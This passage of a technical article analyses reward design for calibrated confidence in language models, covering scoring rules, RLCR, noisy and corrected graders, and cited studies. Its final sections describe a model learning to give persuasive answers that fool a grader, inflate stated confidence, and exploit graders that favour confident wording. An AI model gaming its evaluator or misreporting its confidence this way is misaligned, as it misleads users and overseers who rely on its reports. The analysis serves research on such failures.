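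However, the comparison changes two things at once. The supervised models decided immediately, while the others reasoned first, and reasoning first tends by itself to inflate the probability of the final token. Yaldiz and colleagues therefore developed a form of reinforcement learning that also adjusts the probability of the decision token. They report that it kept the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning and lowered calibration error by up to 9 percentage points.

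### Which results can be compared

The calibration errors of RLCR (0.03) and ConfTuner (0.42) can't be compared directly, even though both methods trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA. RLCR's test supplied the paragraphs containing the answer, while ConfTuner's prompt contained only the question, which helps to explain why the RLCR model got 62% right and the ConfTuner model 29%. The RLCR run scored 640,000 replies, compared with 2,000 for ConfTuner. Damani and colleagues required an exact match, while Li and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the answers. The Amazon figures are even harder to compare, because they concern a token's probability and use bins with equal numbers of answers.

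Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. On the training task, separate predictors often match a model's own stated confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' probe had a calibration error of 0.019 on TriviaQA, slightly better than their trained model's 0.023. On the medical questions, however, the probe's error was 0.210 and the model's was 0.115. Damani and colleagues found the same pattern with their probe. On tasks outside training, their best classifier came close to RLCR on calibration error but had a lower AUROC, 0.58 compared with 0.68.

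All of these models have between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters, so the results are not direct evidence of how the same rewards would affect a much larger model.

### Figures the model rarely writes

Training may not make a model's confidence fully honest, partly because reinforcement learning scores only the replies the model writes. Before training, Llama 3 gave most TriviaQA answers a confidence of 8 or more out of 10. If every reply to a question gives the same answer with 90% confidence, all the rewards are equal, so they don't show that 60% would earn more. Yaldiz and colleagues found an extreme case with token probabilities. They sampled 64 replies per question, and in every model and task they tested, more than 94% of the replies had a decision probability above 0.99. They conclude that reinforcement learning had no calibrated replies to reinforce. A 1-or-0 reward wouldn't have favoured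 calibrated replies even if there had been some.

ConfTuner's exact calculation includes the figures that the model almost never writes, but it gives them little weight. Suppose the honest confidence is 30%, and the model writes either 90% or 30%. The push towards 30% is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the probability of writing 30%. When π is 0.001, the push is about 250 times weaker than when π is 0.5. A model that starts out writing one figure almost every time may therefore need much longer training, which could be one reason for Qwen's poor result.

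A coarse scale adds a smaller error that training cannot remove. In the earlier example, a model is right 97% of the time but can state only 90% or 100%. Its best report is 90% under the logarithmic rule, which leaves a calibration error of 0.07, and 100% under the quadratic rule, which leaves an error of 0.03. The clipped logarithmic reward in *Rewarding Doubt* has the same effect as the logarithmic rule, since it favours 10 out of 10 only above 97.8%. When the model's chances of being right are spread more evenly, the errors above and below each stated figure partly cancel.

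### Dividing by the spread of a group

Yaldiz and colleagues give the usual formula for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which divides the difference between each reply's reward and the group's average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The earlier example of ten questions showed that this division can push a model towards 100% confidence. It can also do so when a model gives one answer several different labels.

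Suppose a model writes four replies with the same answer and labels them 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Answers of this kind are right 70% of the time. The table shows how far each reply's score is from the group's average, and how strongly training reinforces the label on average over many such questions:

| Label | If right | If wrong | Average push | Average push after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
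| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

Training reinforces the honest confidence of 70% most and discourages 90% when scores are not divided by their standard deviation, but reinforces 90% most when they are. The standard deviation is 0.057 when the answer is right and 0.168 when it is wrong, so dividing by it enlarges the updates from right answers about three times as much as those from wrong ones.

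The distortion is worst when the replies in a group are all right or all wrong. In a mixed group, the standard deviation depends mainly on the proportion of right answers and is about the same at 70% right as at 30%, so dividing by it favours one outcome less systematically. Damani and colleagues left out the division in their RLCR runs and suggest that this might help on examples where the model is extremely miscalibrated.

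### When accuracy and calibration pull apart

RLCR sums a correctness reward and a calibration reward, and improving one can lower the other. This is why it gives only a weak incentive to improve on hard questions. At a stated confidence of 20%, for example, the calibration reward cancels 60% of the correctness reward's incentive to answer better.

A second source of interference is that a single reward applies to the whole reply. Suppose the honest confidence is 70%. A right answer labelled 30% receives a reward of 0.51, while a wrong answer labelled 70% receives −0.49. Training then reinforces the bad label and discourages the honest one, only because of the answers that came with them. These effects average out over many replies, but until then they add noise.

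In the HotpotQA run, both parts of the reward rose steadily, so any conflict between them was mild. Damani and colleagues suggest that the two parts may help each other. When they took a model already trained on correctness alone and then trained only its analysis and confidence, its calibration error was 0.08 and its AUROC 0.53, compared with 0.03 and 0.69 for RLCR. Alternatively, they suggest, the correctness-only model may have been a poor starting point. This second explanation fits better with *Rewarding Doubt*, where Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained confidence separately on a different model and reached an AUROC of 0.86.

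### One outcome per forecast

In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) found both noise and interference when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate a team's probability of winning an American football game while it was in progress. The model output only a forecast, so it needed no correctness reward. They scored each forecast against the game's final result and used the betting market as a standard for comparison.

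Rewarding the model according to the actual result failed. Singh and colleagues say this was because a single result is a noisy target and because the training updates corrupted the reasoning the model wrote before its forecast.

To remove the noise, they replaced the result with the share of past games that teams had won from a similar situation. Suppose that share is 70%. Scoring against actual results takes several hundred games to show that a 70% forecast is better than an 80% one, as calculated earlier. Scoring against the share gives the 80% forecast exactly 0.01 less every time.

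To protect the model's reasoning, Singh and colleagues either had the model forecast without reasoning or let it reason and applied the training updates only to the forecast. When trained to forecast without reasoning, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a leading general model with no special training. A simple table of past results matched its Brier score, so the model may have learned little beyond the win rates used as its reward. The researchers attribute the market's small remaining advantage to live information that neither the model nor the table had.

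The accuracy of a win rate also depends on how past cases are grouped. If the quarterback has just been injured and the grouping ignores injuries, the reward still favours the average win rate for all teams in that position. An estimate from only 100 past cases would typically be off by about 4.6 percentage points. The method replaces the noise of single results with a risk of systematic error.

A developer could try something similar in question answering by scoring a model's confidence against the share of its 32 replies to a question that are right. But this share is the same for every reply to that question. If half the replies name Canberra as Australia's capital and half name Sydney, the reward would favour giving both answers 50% confidence. Scoring each reply on whether it is right is noisier, but it rewards the model for giving Canberra higher confidence when it has reason to.

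## What the rule elicits from a grader with fixed errors

When no exact check is available, a learned grader's verdict g takes the place of the outcome a, and the reward becomes S(q, g) = 1 − (q − g)². The earlier derivation still applies, because it requires only a quantity that is 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise. Let m be the expected verdict, which is the probability, given what the model knows, that the grader accepts the answer. With m in place of p, the expected score is

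E = 1 − m(1 − m) − (q − m)²

so the best report is q = m. The rule is still strictly proper, but for the verdict instead of the truth. A model that is certain its answer is wrong, and expects the grader to accept it four times in ten, earns the most by stating 40%.

How far m is from p depends on the grader's errors. In the simplest case, the grader's error rates are fixed, and its verdicts don't change with the model's stated confidence or how persuasively it argues.

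### Fixed error rates

The false acceptance rate e0 is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and the false rejection rate e1 is the share of right answers that it rejects. With probability p(1 − e1), the answer is right and the grader accepts it. With probability (1 − p)e0, the answer is wrong and the grader accepts it anyway. Adding the two gives

m = e0 + (1 − e0 − e1)p

The table shows the best report for a grader with e0 = 0.2 and e1 = 0.1, and for one with the error rates that Choi and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5 on MMMU-Pro, 0.402 and 0.156.

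| Success probability | Best report, e0 = 0.2 and e1 = 0.1 | Best report, GPT-5.5's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Both graders narrow the range of confidence the model should report. With the first grader, the best report is never below 20% or above 90%. It is honest only at p = e0/(e0 + e1), which is two thirds for this grader. The model should overstate its confidence below that point and understate it above.

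If e0 + e1 is below 1, m rises with p, so an answer that is more likely to be right still gets a higher stated confidence, and AUROC is the same as with honest reports. If e0 + e1 equals 1, the grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and the best report is the same for every answer. If e0 + e1 is above 1, an answer that is more likely to be right gets a lower stated confidence. A user who knows both rates can recover p from a report m with p = (m − e0)/(1 − e0 − e1). Under the first grader, a stated 76% means an 80% chance of being right.

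Adding a correctness reward doesn't correct the reported confidences. If both parts of RLCR use the grader's verdict instead of the true outcome, the best report for an answer earns m² on average, so the answer most likely to be right is still the best one to give. But the threshold for refusing shifts. With the first grader, a refusal reward of 0.25 lowers the threshold from the intended 50% to 43%, because answering is best whenever m is above 0.5, which happens when p is above 43%.

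### What the studies of noisy correctness rewards show

Two studies have trained models on grader verdicts with deliberately added errors, rewarding only correctness. With fixed error rates e0 and e1, a right answer earns on average 1 − e0 − e1 more than a wrong one, instead of 1 more. The errors therefore weaken the training signal without changing which answers it favours, so accuracy should not fall much.

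In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs for 374 problems, rewarding each program with the share of three tests that it passed. In their main experiment, they sometimes inverted every test result for all the programs written for a problem. They evaluated the model on 90 other problems without any inversion. After training on correct results, it scored 0.890. Inverting the results up to 20% of the time changed this score by no more than 1 point, while 25% lowered it by 1.4 points and 30% by 2.0 points. At 40%, the score fell substantially. The uncertainty is larger than most of these differences. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

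The same errors would damage stated confidence much more than accuracy. If a grader inverts 20% of its verdicts at random, then m = 0.2 + 0.6p. A model certain of being right then maximizes its expected reward by stating 80%, and one certain of being wrong does so by stating 20%. Neither study trained stated confidence, so their finding that models tolerate noise can't be extended from accuracy to calibration.

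Plesner and colleagues also inverted results in other patterns, always at a rate of 10%. The average reward for a program is the same in each pattern, but the trained models differed:

| What one inversion affects | Final score of Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|
| No inversions | 0.884 |
| Every test, for all programs in the group | 0.883 |
| One test, for all programs in the group | 0.881 |
| Every test, for one program | 0.863 |
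| One test, for one program | 0.852 |

An error that inverts the whole group exactly reverses each program's standing relative to the others. At an error rate of 10%, there are nine correct pushes for each reversed one, so the average push keeps its direction and 80% of its strength. An error in a single program also changes the group's average and standard deviation, which distorts the other programs' rewards. Each of the last three rows is based on only two runs.

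Errors by real graders can be worse. When Plesner and colleagues used a language model as a judge to predict test results instead of running the tests, the best score during training was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 with real tests. Each result comes from a single run, and the two judges differed in both the number and the kinds of errors they made.

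Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tried to correct for the errors during training on mathematics. One of their methods replaces the verdict with

â = (g − e0)/(1 − e0 − e1)

With e0 = 0.2 and e1 = 0.1, an accepted answer counts as 1.14 and a rejected one as −0.29. The average of â over the grader's errors is a. The other method needs only e1. It weights accepted answers by e1 and rejected ones by e1 − 1, so the average weight is zero for right answers and negative for wrong ones.

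The first correction has no effect if the training algorithm then normalizes rewards within a group, because subtracting one constant and dividing by another leaves the normalized rewards unchanged. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in the update without normalizing them. Their corrected runs differ from the uncorrected ones in normalization too, so it is hard to tell how much the correction itself contributed.

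In the hardest test, the verifier's errors depended on the format of the answer. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers throughout, but rejected 5% of right answers in the standard format and 45% in riskier formats, such as decimals. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six mathematics tests before training. Training on the uncorrected verdicts lowered this to 17.6%, while training with the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%.

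Such errors can change the order of the answers. A decimal answer with a 90% chance of being right has an expected verdict of 0.02 + 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.515, while an answer in the standard format with a 50% chance has one of 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.575. The verdict-based reward therefore favours the answer that is less likely to be right, and the optimal stated confidence is also higher for that answer. The order is guaranteed to stay the same only if the error rates are the same for all answers.

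### Graded scores

Some graders give a score s anywhere between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. The reward is then 1 − (q − s)². To find the best report, write q − s as (q − E[s]) + (E[s] − s), where E[s] is the average score the grader would give, based on what the model knows. When this sum is squared and averaged, the cross term vanishes, which leaves

E[(q − s)²] = (q − E[s])² + Var(s)

The variance of the grader's score doesn't depend on the report q, so the best report is the average score. If a grader is equally likely to give an answer 0.5 or 0.9, the best report is 70%, with an expected reward of 0.96. If a grader gives only yes or no and accepts the answer 70% of the time, the best report is still 70%, but the expected reward is 0.79.

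The error-rate formula still holds if e0 is the average score of wrong answers and e1 is 1 minus the average score of right answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) measured both for nine graders of short factual answers. Human annotators looked up the facts and labelled 400 answers, 384 of them as correct or incorrect. The table gives the best reports calculated from the results for four of the graders, assuming that e0 and e1 are the same for every question.

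| Grader | Best report if surely wrong | If 50% likely to be right | If surely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| BEM, a model trained to recognize equivalent answers | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Language model comparing with references, yes or no | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| FactForm | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

FactForm is Feng and colleagues' own grader. A language model first retrieves evidence using only the question, so the answer can't influence the search. It then fills in a fixed form about the answer, and a program turns the form into a score. FactForm's advantage comes mainly from correct answers that are missing from the list of reference answers.

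Graded scores cause a further problem when the model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. If the graded score s replaces the outcome in RLCR, an answer given with the best confidence report has an expected reward of E[s] − Var(s). A bland answer that always scores 0.6 then earns 0.6, while an answer with a 75% chance of scoring 1 and a 25% chance of scoring 0 earns 0.75 − 0.1875 = 0.5625 on average. The reward therefore favors the bland answer, even though its average score is lower. The RLCR theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers only outcomes of 0 or 1, for which the average determines the variance.

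### The condition for honesty

Since the best report is the grader's average score given what the model knows, the condition for honesty is

E[s | what the model knows] = p

For a yes-or-no grader, the left side is m. Shen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the style vectors in their marketplace. Without a floor, the best report is the measurement the seller expects from the platform, or the nearest report the rules allow. This report equals the true style only if the measurement is unbiased.

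Even when a grader accepts the right share of answers overall, the rule can still reward misreported confidence. Suppose two thirds of a model's answers are right. The grader with e0 = 0.2 and e1 = 0.1 then wrongly accepts 6.7% of all answers and wrongly rejects another 6.7%, so the share it accepts equals the model's accuracy. But the best report is 83% for answers that are 90% likely to be right, and 41% for answers that are 30% likely to be right.

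Calibrated grader scores aren't enough to elicit honest confidence either. Suppose a model is right on 90% of history questions and 50% of chemistry questions, and answers equal numbers of both. A grader that can't tell the subjects apart and gives every answer 0.7 is perfectly calibrated overall. The model then maximizes its expected reward by stating 70% confidence on both subjects, which hides what it knows about its own reliability.

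Honest reporting can still be optimal when the grader has more information than the model. Suppose the model assigns an answer a 70% chance of being right, while a better-informed grader would give it either 0.95 or 0.2. If the grader uses all the model's information and is calibrated given that information, it must give the higher score two thirds of the time. The average score is then 0.7, so the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting 70%.

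### Thresholds and predictable verdicts

Cai and colleagues note that developers often convert verifier scores to 0 or 1 to make it harder for models to exploit the verifier. This can remove the information needed to reward honest confidence. Suppose the grader gives 0.7 to answers that are right 70% of the time. If the reward uses the score itself, the best report is 70%. If the developer rounds every score above 0.5 to 1, the best report for these answers is 100%. Similarly, a score of 0.3 is rounded to 0, so the best report is 0%.

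If the scores vary, thresholding elicits the probability that the score exceeds the threshold. For example, scores spread evenly between 0.4 and 1 average 0.7, but five sixths of them exceed a threshold of 0.5, so the best report is 83%. A developer who needs a yes-or-no verdict could instead draw it at random, using the score as the probability of a yes. The average verdict then equals the average score, but the randomness makes training noisier.

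A similar problem arises when the model can predict the verdict exactly. Then m is 0 or 1, so the best report is 0% or 100%, whatever the chance that the answer is right. Suppose the grader only compares text, and the model knows that all the reference answers are decimals. If the model writes 3/2, its best report is 0% confidence, even if it knows the answer is right.

Fixed error rates describe a grader's errors across many answers, but during training a model can learn to predict the verdict on individual answers. A deterministic grader always gives the same verdict on the same answer, so the expected verdict lies between 0 and 1 only because the model can't predict the verdict with certainty. As its predictions improve, the confidence reports that maximize its expected reward move towards 0% or 100%.

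### Correcting for known errors

A developer who knows the grader's error rates can adjust the reward to correct for them. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) uses this idea to score human forecasters when the real outcome is unavailable. An earlier version, *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018), gives the formula, adapted from research on training with mislabelled data.

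Let C(q, 1) be the corrected reward when the grader accepts an answer, and C(q, 0) the reward when it rejects one. The average reward for a right answer should be S(q, 1), and the average for a wrong answer should be S(q, 0):

(1 − e1)C(q, 1) + e1C(q, 0) = S(q, 1)

e0C(q, 1) + (1 − e0)C(q, 0) = S(q, 0)

These are two linear equations in two unknowns, and their solution is

C(q, 1) = [(1 − e0)S(q, 1) − e1S(q, 0)]/(1 − e0 − e1)

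C(q, 0) = [(1 − e1)S(q, 0) − e0S(q, 1)]/(1 − e0 − e1)

Substituting the solution into the first equation confirms it. The terms with S(q, 0) cancel, and S(q, 1) is multiplied by (1 − e1)(1 − e0) − e0e1, which equals 1 − e0 − e1 and cancels the denominator. The second equation can be checked the same way. The corrected reward therefore averages S(q, a) whether the answer is right or wrong, so the model's expected reward is the same as with the real outcome, and the best report is q = p.

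For e0 = 0.2 and e1 = 0.1, the corrected rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.143 | 1.286 |
| 50% | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 80% | 1.046 | 0.189 |
| 90% | 1.104 | −0.039 |
| 100% | 1.143 | −0.286 |

At a stated confidence of 80%, a right answer gets 1.046 nine times in ten and 0.189 otherwise, which averages 0.96. A wrong answer gets 1.046 two times in ten and 0.189 otherwise, which averages 0.36. These averages equal the scores S gives to right and wrong answers at that confidence.

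The RLCR reward, 2qa − q², is even simpler to correct. Replacing a with Cai and colleagues' â gives 2qâ − q², and an honest report again earns p² on average. Unlike the correction to a plain correctness reward, this one doesn't cancel when the algorithm normalizes rewards within a group of differently labelled replies, because the effect of â depends on q.

The correction removes the bias but can't restore the information that the grader's errors destroyed. With the real outcome, it takes about 336 answers to show that a label of 80% does worse than an honest 70%. In general, the corrected reward needs

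16m(1 − m)/[(1 − e0 − e1)²(q − p)²]

answers. This comes to about 700 for e0 = 0.2 and e1 = 0.1, and about 1,680 for GPT-5.5's error rates on MMMU-Pro.

The developer also needs accurate error rates, because correcting for too many false rejections encourages overconfidence. Suppose e0 is 0.2 and e1 is 0.1, but the developer overestimates e1 and corrects for 0.2. The best report is then 0.7p/0.6, or about 1.17p, up to a maximum of 100%. A model with an 80% chance of being right should state 93%, and one with a chance above 86% should state 100%.

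*Replication Markets* (2020) notes that the remaining difficulty is finding a substitute outcome with known error rates. Liu and Chen estimate the rates from how often independent graders agree. Suppose 60% of the answers are right and several independent graders, each with e0 = 0.2 and e1 = 0.1, judge every answer. One grader accepts 62% of the answers, two graders both accept 50.2%, and three graders all accept 44.1%. Given that 60% are right, only these error rates produce all three figures. Liu and Chen show that knowing whether more or fewer than half of the answers are right is enough, even without the exact share.

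This method requires the graders' errors to be independent given whether the answer is right. Language models that share a mistaken belief will accept the same wrong answers, and their agreement will look like evidence of accuracy. Checking a sample of answers against the truth avoids this assumption.

### A zero floor on the corrected score

The corrected reward can fall outside S's range of 0 to 1. In the example, it ranges from −0.286 to 1.286. It is negative for accepted answers labelled with confidence below about 6% and for rejected answers labelled with confidence above about 88%. Setting these negative values to zero creates a binding floor, with the same effect as the floors discussed earlier.

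As before, the best report is the honest one, 100% or 0%. Between 6% and 88%, an honest report still earns 1 − p(1 − p) on average. Above 88% a rejected answer earns 0, and claiming 100% earns

(0.2 + 0.7p) × 1.143 = 0.229 + 0.8p

Below 6% an accepted answer earns 0, and claiming 0% earns

(0.8 − 0.7p) × 1.286 = 1.029 − 0.9p

The honest payoff equals the payoff for claiming 100% when p² − 1.8p + 0.771 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is p = 0.704. It equals the payoff for claiming 0% when p² − 0.1p − 0.029 = 0, which gives p = 0.226. So a model does best to claim 100% if its belief is above about 0.70, and 0% if its belief is below about 0.23. At p = 0.8, an honest report earns 0.84 and claiming 100% earns 0.869.

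Rescaling avoids the problem. Adding 0.286 to the corrected reward and dividing the sum by 1.571 keeps the reward between 0 and 1, and honesty is still best. The penalty for misstating confidence falls to 0.64(q − p)². With GPT-5.5's error rates it would fall to about 0.35(q − p)², so a poor grader leaves only a weak incentive for honesty when the reward must stay between 0 and 1.

There is also a way to avoid negative scores from the start. The developer can convert the stated confidence into the corresponding chance of acceptance and score that figure against the verdict:

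1 − (e0 + (1 − e0 − e1)q − g)²

This reward always lies between 0 and 1. It is highest on average when the converted figure equals m, which happens exactly when q = p. Reporting q instead of p lowers the average reward by (1 − e0 − e1)²(q − p)², or 0.49(q − p)² in the example, somewhat less than with rescaling.

### When reference matching picks the wrong confidence rule

Feng and colleagues have shown how uncorrected grading errors can affect a model's stated confidence in practice. They used the Brier score, which depends on the labels in the same way as the quadratic reward, to choose between ways of adjusting that confidence. They didn't train a model with the quadratic reward.

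Their pilot study used 300 factual questions from three sets. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a compressed version of Qwen3-8B answered each question and stated a confidence. The researchers compared four rules. The first keeps the stated confidence, and the second gives every answer the same figure. The other two recalibrate the stated confidence, one with a smooth curve and one with a step function that never decreases. They fitted the rules and chose the best one for each combination of model and question set, using exact match with the reference answers as the only label.

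After fixing every choice, they had two people label answers to questions set aside for the test, with a third settling disagreements. The annotators judged 115 answers correct and 26 incorrect. Most of the others were refusals. On these 141 answers, exact match and human judgement led to opposite conclusions:

| Labels | Brier score of chosen rules minus that of unadjusted confidence |
|---|---|
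| Exact match | −0.239 |
| Human | +0.103 (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166) |

A negative figure favours the chosen rules. The answers and the confidence figures were the same in both comparisons, and only the labels differed.

Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones, so e0 was 0 and e1 was about 0.42. If these error rates were constant, the error-rate formula would give m = 0.58p, and even a certain answer would get a confidence of only 58%. The rules chosen using exact match did lower confidence in many correct answers. A user who relied only on answers with at least 80% confidence would have accepted 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 with these rules than with the unadjusted confidence, while rejecting only 7.8 more wrong ones.

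Feng and colleagues derive how much each grading error changes the comparison between two rules. If rule A gives an answer the confidence qA and rule B gives it qB, replacing the true outcome a with a grade s changes the difference between their squared errors by

−2(qA − qB)(s − a)

One correct answer in the pilot had an unadjusted confidence of 100%, which the step function lowered to 72%. Exact match marked the answer wrong, so s − a = −1, which moved the comparison by 0.56 in favour of the step function. An error has no effect if the two rules give the answer the same confidence, and a large effect if they disagree strongly. A grader's overall error rate therefore doesn't determine whether it will lead to the wrong choice. Exact match led to the wrong choice because all its errors were false rejections, which consistently favoured whichever rule gave the rejected answer less confidence.

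Looser matching, which counted an answer as correct whenever it contained a reference answer, reduced the false rejections from 48 to 19 but accepted two of the 26 wrong answers. The language model judges Feng and colleagues tried all agreed with the human choice when the pilot answers were pooled, but not always within each combination of model and question set.

The effect was much weaker in a repeat of the study on 255 new questions. The rule selected using exact match again scored better under exact match, by 0.121. Under human labels it was worse by 0.017 (95% interval −0.031 to 0.060), so the data don't show a reliable difference. It was clearly worse, by 0.051, only when refusals counted as wrong answers.

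The evidence that better graders lead to better choices is also limited. On both sets of questions, FactForm selected the rule that was best according to human labels, but Feng and colleagues had used those answers to develop it. On 998 other answers, the rule it selected was only 0.002 worse than the best. Most other graders selected the same rule, but exact match and a word-overlap measure selected the same confidence for every answer, which was 0.042 worse.

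## When the model can influence the verdict

Correcting for a grader's errors works only if the error rates stay the same whatever the model writes. During training, a model can learn which answers the grader tends to accept. If the grader also reads the stated confidence, that can change the verdict too. The stated confidence may also affect other things, such as whether anyone checks the answer or whether the model may act without permission.

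### Answers chosen to please the grader

When the verdict determines the RLCR reward, the best report earns m² on average, so the model should give the answer that the grader is most likely to accept. That need not be the one most likely to be right. Suppose the model can choose between a plain answer and a persuasive one:

| | Plain answer | Persuasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | 0.6 | 0.3 |
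| Chance that the grader accepts it | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Best confidence to state | 60% | 80% |
| Expected reward from the verdict | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Expected reward from the real outcome, with honest confidence | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The model earns the most reward by giving the answer that is right 30% of the time and stating 80% confidence in it. The grader accepts 80% of such answers, so a developer who compares the model's confidence with the verdicts will find it perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence is 50 percentage points higher than its accuracy.

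The calibration term makes this incentive stronger when m is above one half. Raising the chance of acceptance from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 0.28 to the RLCR reward, but only 0.20 to a plain reward for acceptance.

Correcting for the grader's average errors also makes the problem worse here. If the developer assumes e0 = 0.2 and e1 = 0.1, the best report for the persuasive answer becomes (0.8 − 0.2)/0.7, or 86%. The correction treats the high acceptance rate as evidence that the answer is right, but the grader accepts at least 71% of wrong answers of this kind.

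Here we can no longer assume that the answer with the highest m also has the highest p. Some evidence suggests that training can go wrong in this way. When Cai and colleagues used a verifier whose errors depended on the format of the answer, training on its uncorrected verdicts lowered accuracy in mathematics. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) also cites a proof by Lang and co-authors that training on human feedback can produce models that deceptively inflate their performance if the evaluator sees only part of what they did. But Cai and colleagues rewarded only acceptance, and the proof involves no confidence score, so neither result shows how far a model trained with RLCR and a learned grader would go wrong in this way.

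### Verdicts that respond to the stated confidence

A grader that reads the whole reply may accept the same answer more often when it comes with a higher confidence. The expected verdict is then a function m(q), and the expected quadratic score is

E = 1 − m(q)(1 − q)² − [1 − m(q)]q²

Its slope is

2(m − q) + m′(q)(2q − 1)

The term 2(m − q) is the usual push towards the acceptance rate, and the other term comes from the change in the verdict. An accepted answer scores 2q − 1 more than a rejected one with the same label, so the model gains by making acceptance more likely whenever q is above one half.

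Suppose m(q) = 0.6 + 0.2q, so that the grader accepts an answer 60% of the time at a stated confidence of 0% and 80% of the time at 100%. A stated confidence of 75% would be accurate about the verdict, because the grader then accepts 75% of the answers. But the slope is 1 − 1.2q, which is zero at about 83%:

| Stated confidence | Acceptance rate | Quadratic score | RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|
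| 60% | 72.0% | 0.784 | 0.504 |
| 75% | 75.0% | 0.813 | 0.563 |
| 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.817 | 0.583 |
| 100% | 80.0% | 0.800 | 0.600 |

Under the quadratic score alone, the model does best by stating 83% confidence, at which the grader accepts 77% of its answers. Under RLCR, which also rewards acceptance directly, it does best by stating 100%. The slope of the expected RLCR reward is 2(m − q) + 2qm′(q), where q is the stated confidence and m is the acceptance rate at that confidence. The second term is positive when the grader favours confidence, so such a grader always pushes the report upwards.

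The quadratic score alone can also push the model's reported confidence downwards. Suppose the probability of acceptance is m(q) = 0.2 + 0.2q when the model reports confidence q. A report of 25% would be accurate, but the report with the highest expected score is about 17%. The score rewards the model for predictable verdicts, and the model makes rejection more certain by lowering its reported confidence.

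The proof that honest reports earn the highest expected reward assumes that the report has no effect on the event it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, but most later work leaves it unstated.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that influence their own outcomes. In the paper, a forecast is honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches the forecaster's belief once the forecast is known. In the grader example, the fixed point is 75%.

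In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run, given a published forecast of q, is

q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate, but under the quadratic rule the forecaster gets the highest expected score by predicting a run with certainty. That forecast raises the probability of a run to 94.6%, so it is inaccurate and harms the bank. Its expected score is 0.946, compared with 0.91 for an accurate forecast of 10% or 90%.

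Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under every strictly proper rule, the best report may not be a fixed point, even if the forecast has only a weak influence and there is only one fixed point. When they draw the relation between forecast and outcome at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report is almost never a fixed point, except possibly at the extremes. In their simulations with the quadratic rule, errors above 5 to 10% were common.

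The size of the error depends on the scoring rule. For a proper rule with curve G, whose slope is G′ and whose curvature is G″, a best report between 0% and 100% satisfies

q − m = m′(q)G′(q)/G″(q)

For the quadratic rule, G′(q) is 2q − 1 and G″ is 2, which gives the 7-point gap in the grader example. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a developer can make the gap as small as desired by choosing another rule, provided the report's influence has a known limit. They also prove this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

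When the score must stay between 0 and 1, shrinking the gap can greatly weaken the penalty for some errors. The curve e^(10q) reduces the gap from 7 points to 2, with the model stating 77.5% and the grader accepting 75.5%. But once rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, this rule penalizes small errors around a stated confidence of 30% about 1/200 as much as the quadratic rule does.

Another way to reach the fixed point is to train on old verdicts as if changing the model's confidence would not change them. Suppose the model starts at a stated confidence of 90%. The grader accepts 78% of its answers, so the developer trains it to state 78%. The grader then accepts 75.6%, and further rounds bring the figure down to 75%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this kind of repeated fitting leads to fixed points, or close to them, in their setting. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead rewards each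 reply based on a verdict that its own confidence helped to produce, so the model can learn to exploit the effect. Even at the fixed point, the stated 75% is honest only about the grader's verdict and may be far from the answer's chance of being right.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that strictly proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the event they predict. In Chan's model, which includes audits, a simple class of scoring rules removes this incentive.

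### Do graders favour confident wording?

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this on reward models from 2023 and 2024. They used RewardBench, a set of paired replies in which one is better than the other. To each reply they added a random confidence, either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3). The table shows how often two of the models preferred the first reply in each comparison:

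| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Better reply: high confidence against low | 97% | 60% |
| Worse reply: high confidence against low | 87% | 59% |
| Worse reply with high confidence against better reply with low | 59% | 36% |
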